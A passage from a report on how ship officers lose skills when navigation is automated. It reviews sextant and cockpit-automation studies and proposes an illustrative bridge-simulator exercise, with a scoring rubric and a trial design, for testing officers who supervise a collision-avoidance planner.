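Officers also have to retain what they learn in training. Bainbridge expected operators to lose the skills they no longer use once a task is automated, and many captains and mates fear the same. The closest evidence from ships concerns the sextant, the instrument for fixing a position by the sun and stars, which satellite receivers have almost entirely replaced.

In *An Exploratory Study to Measure Sextant Technical Skills* (2026), Leclerc and Obeng tested 34 working seafarers, from cadets to captains, aboard ships in port. All had learned to use a sextant during their education. Only one correctly named all nine parts marked in a picture of a sextant, choosing from a list of 14. Ten handed back a blank sheet when asked to pick out the three errors that a navigator can correct by adjustment. When Leclerc and Obeng then offered them a real sextant that needed adjusting,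 all 34 declined.

The study tested people only once, so although the results look like severe loss of skill, they can't show how much people knew before or how quickly they forgot it. Someone may refuse a practical test because they are busy or don't want to fail in front of a stranger. Naming parts also doesn't test whether someone can use them. Scores had no significant connection with age, rank, years at sea or how often people said they used a sextant, though a study of 34 people could detect only a fairly strong connection.

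Evidence from aviation is closer to the backup officer's work. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying the amount of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

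If ships are like aircraft, officers will remember how to steer long after they have become slow to judge a crossing situation or suspect a faulty compass. This affects which remedy makes sense, but it is an inference from a small group of aircraft pilots, who still fly most landings by hand.

The US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines in 2013 to encourage manual flying when conditions are suitable. The equivalent at sea would be a scheduled manual watch. To practise the skills most at risk, the officer would have to take over from the planner as well as the autopilot, finding the targets, deciding which rule applies and choosing the manoeuvre. An hour of steering by hand across an empty ocean would give the officer very little practice.

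Companies will find it hard to choose when to hold such watches, because light traffic is safe but teaches little, and officers who are out of practice are most likely to make mistakes in dense traffic. One compromise is to leave the system in control but hide its plan until the officer has decided what to do about each approaching ship. If the plan differs from the officer's decision, the officer has to find out why, which also builds knowledge of how the planner works. Officers would still need a simulator for encounters too dangerous to practise at sea. Trials would have to establish how often either kind of practice is necessary.

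### An illustrative exercise

The exercise below is an untested illustration of how to combine these findings. It takes a little over an hour in a bridge simulator and uses the container ship and tanker from the earlier examples. The container ship is heading north and the tanker west, both at 12 knots. The trainee works alone and has ordinary paperwork to do. The instructor resets the ship between parts, so a trainee who fails one can still show ability in the next.

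A hidden input fault begins five minutes into the watch, when the main gyrocompass starts to drift by one degree a minute. The second compass works normally. No alarm sounds for the first twelve minutes of the fault.

A tanker 4 miles east and 4 miles north of the ship approaches from starboard on a collision course. Most officers would expect a turn to starboard, but a fishing boat blocks the turn, so the system slows to 6 knots. This manoeuvre is odd but defensible. The ship will pass 1.79 miles from the tanker, so the right response is to leave the system alone.

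Five minutes after the ship slows down, the instructor freezes the picture and asks what the system would do if it lost the tanker's track now. With a planner that drops lost targets and returns to the original speed, the ship would speed up and pass about 0.35 miles from the tanker.

**A late takeover.** The trainee leaves the bridge to do paperwork in another room. Another ship approaches on the same kind of collision course, and the system calls for help only ten minutes before the ships would collide. The takeover controls work exactly as they do on the trainee's own ship, including any button that has to be held down. A 40-degree turn to starboard makes the ships pass about 0.7 miles apart if the trainee is on the new course three minutes after the call, 0.5 miles if it takes five minutes and 0.2 miles if it takes eight. The masters surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues thought they needed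 three minutes just to reach the bridge and understand an emergency, so 0.7 miles would be an excellent result.

| Ability | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the input data | Names the faulty compass within 10 minutes, after checking it against another source | Notices later, or notices the turn but blames the steering | Doesn't notice |
| Understanding why the system acted | Leaves the system alone and identifies the fishing boat as the reason | Leaves it alone without knowing why | Takes over needlessly |
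| Knowing the system's principles | Predicts that the ship will speed up, and roughly when | Knows that the system drops lost targets, but not what the ship will do next | Expects it to keep avoiding the tanker |
| Resuming manual control | Takes control at the first attempt and passes at least 0.5 miles clear | Passes 0.2 to 0.5 miles clear, or needs several attempts to take control | Passes closer, or never gains control |

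The ten-minute limit for the compass is demanding, given that the fastest of the 60 people at Newcastle took almost seven minutes. The instructor should report the four scores separately, because an officer who handles the ship superbly but never notices the compass could still total 6. That officer needs different training from one who lost two points elsewhere.

Trainees will tell one another about the exercise, so it needs several versions. Some should have no compass fault, to catch people who report one out of habit. In another, a shoal blocks the starboard side and the system turns to port across the tanker's bow, as the planner in the earlier example would. The trainee should step in and slow the ship, but one who has learned only that odd manoeuvres have good reasons will get it wrong. Two assessors should mark each recording independently, using behavioural markers like Lynch's to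 note how the trainee reached each decision.

To find out whether practising this way helps, researchers could randomly assign officers to four groups: one with behavioural training, one with lessons on the relevant faults, one with both and one with neither. They should test the officers on a fault that none of the lessons mentioned, then repeat the test with a different fault six months later. If one kind of training raised the share of officers who noticed the fault from 50% to 70%, the researchers would need about 93 officers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The total of about 372 is more than six times the number who took part at Newcastle, and probably more than the number of officers who have stood a watch on a ship with a working planner.
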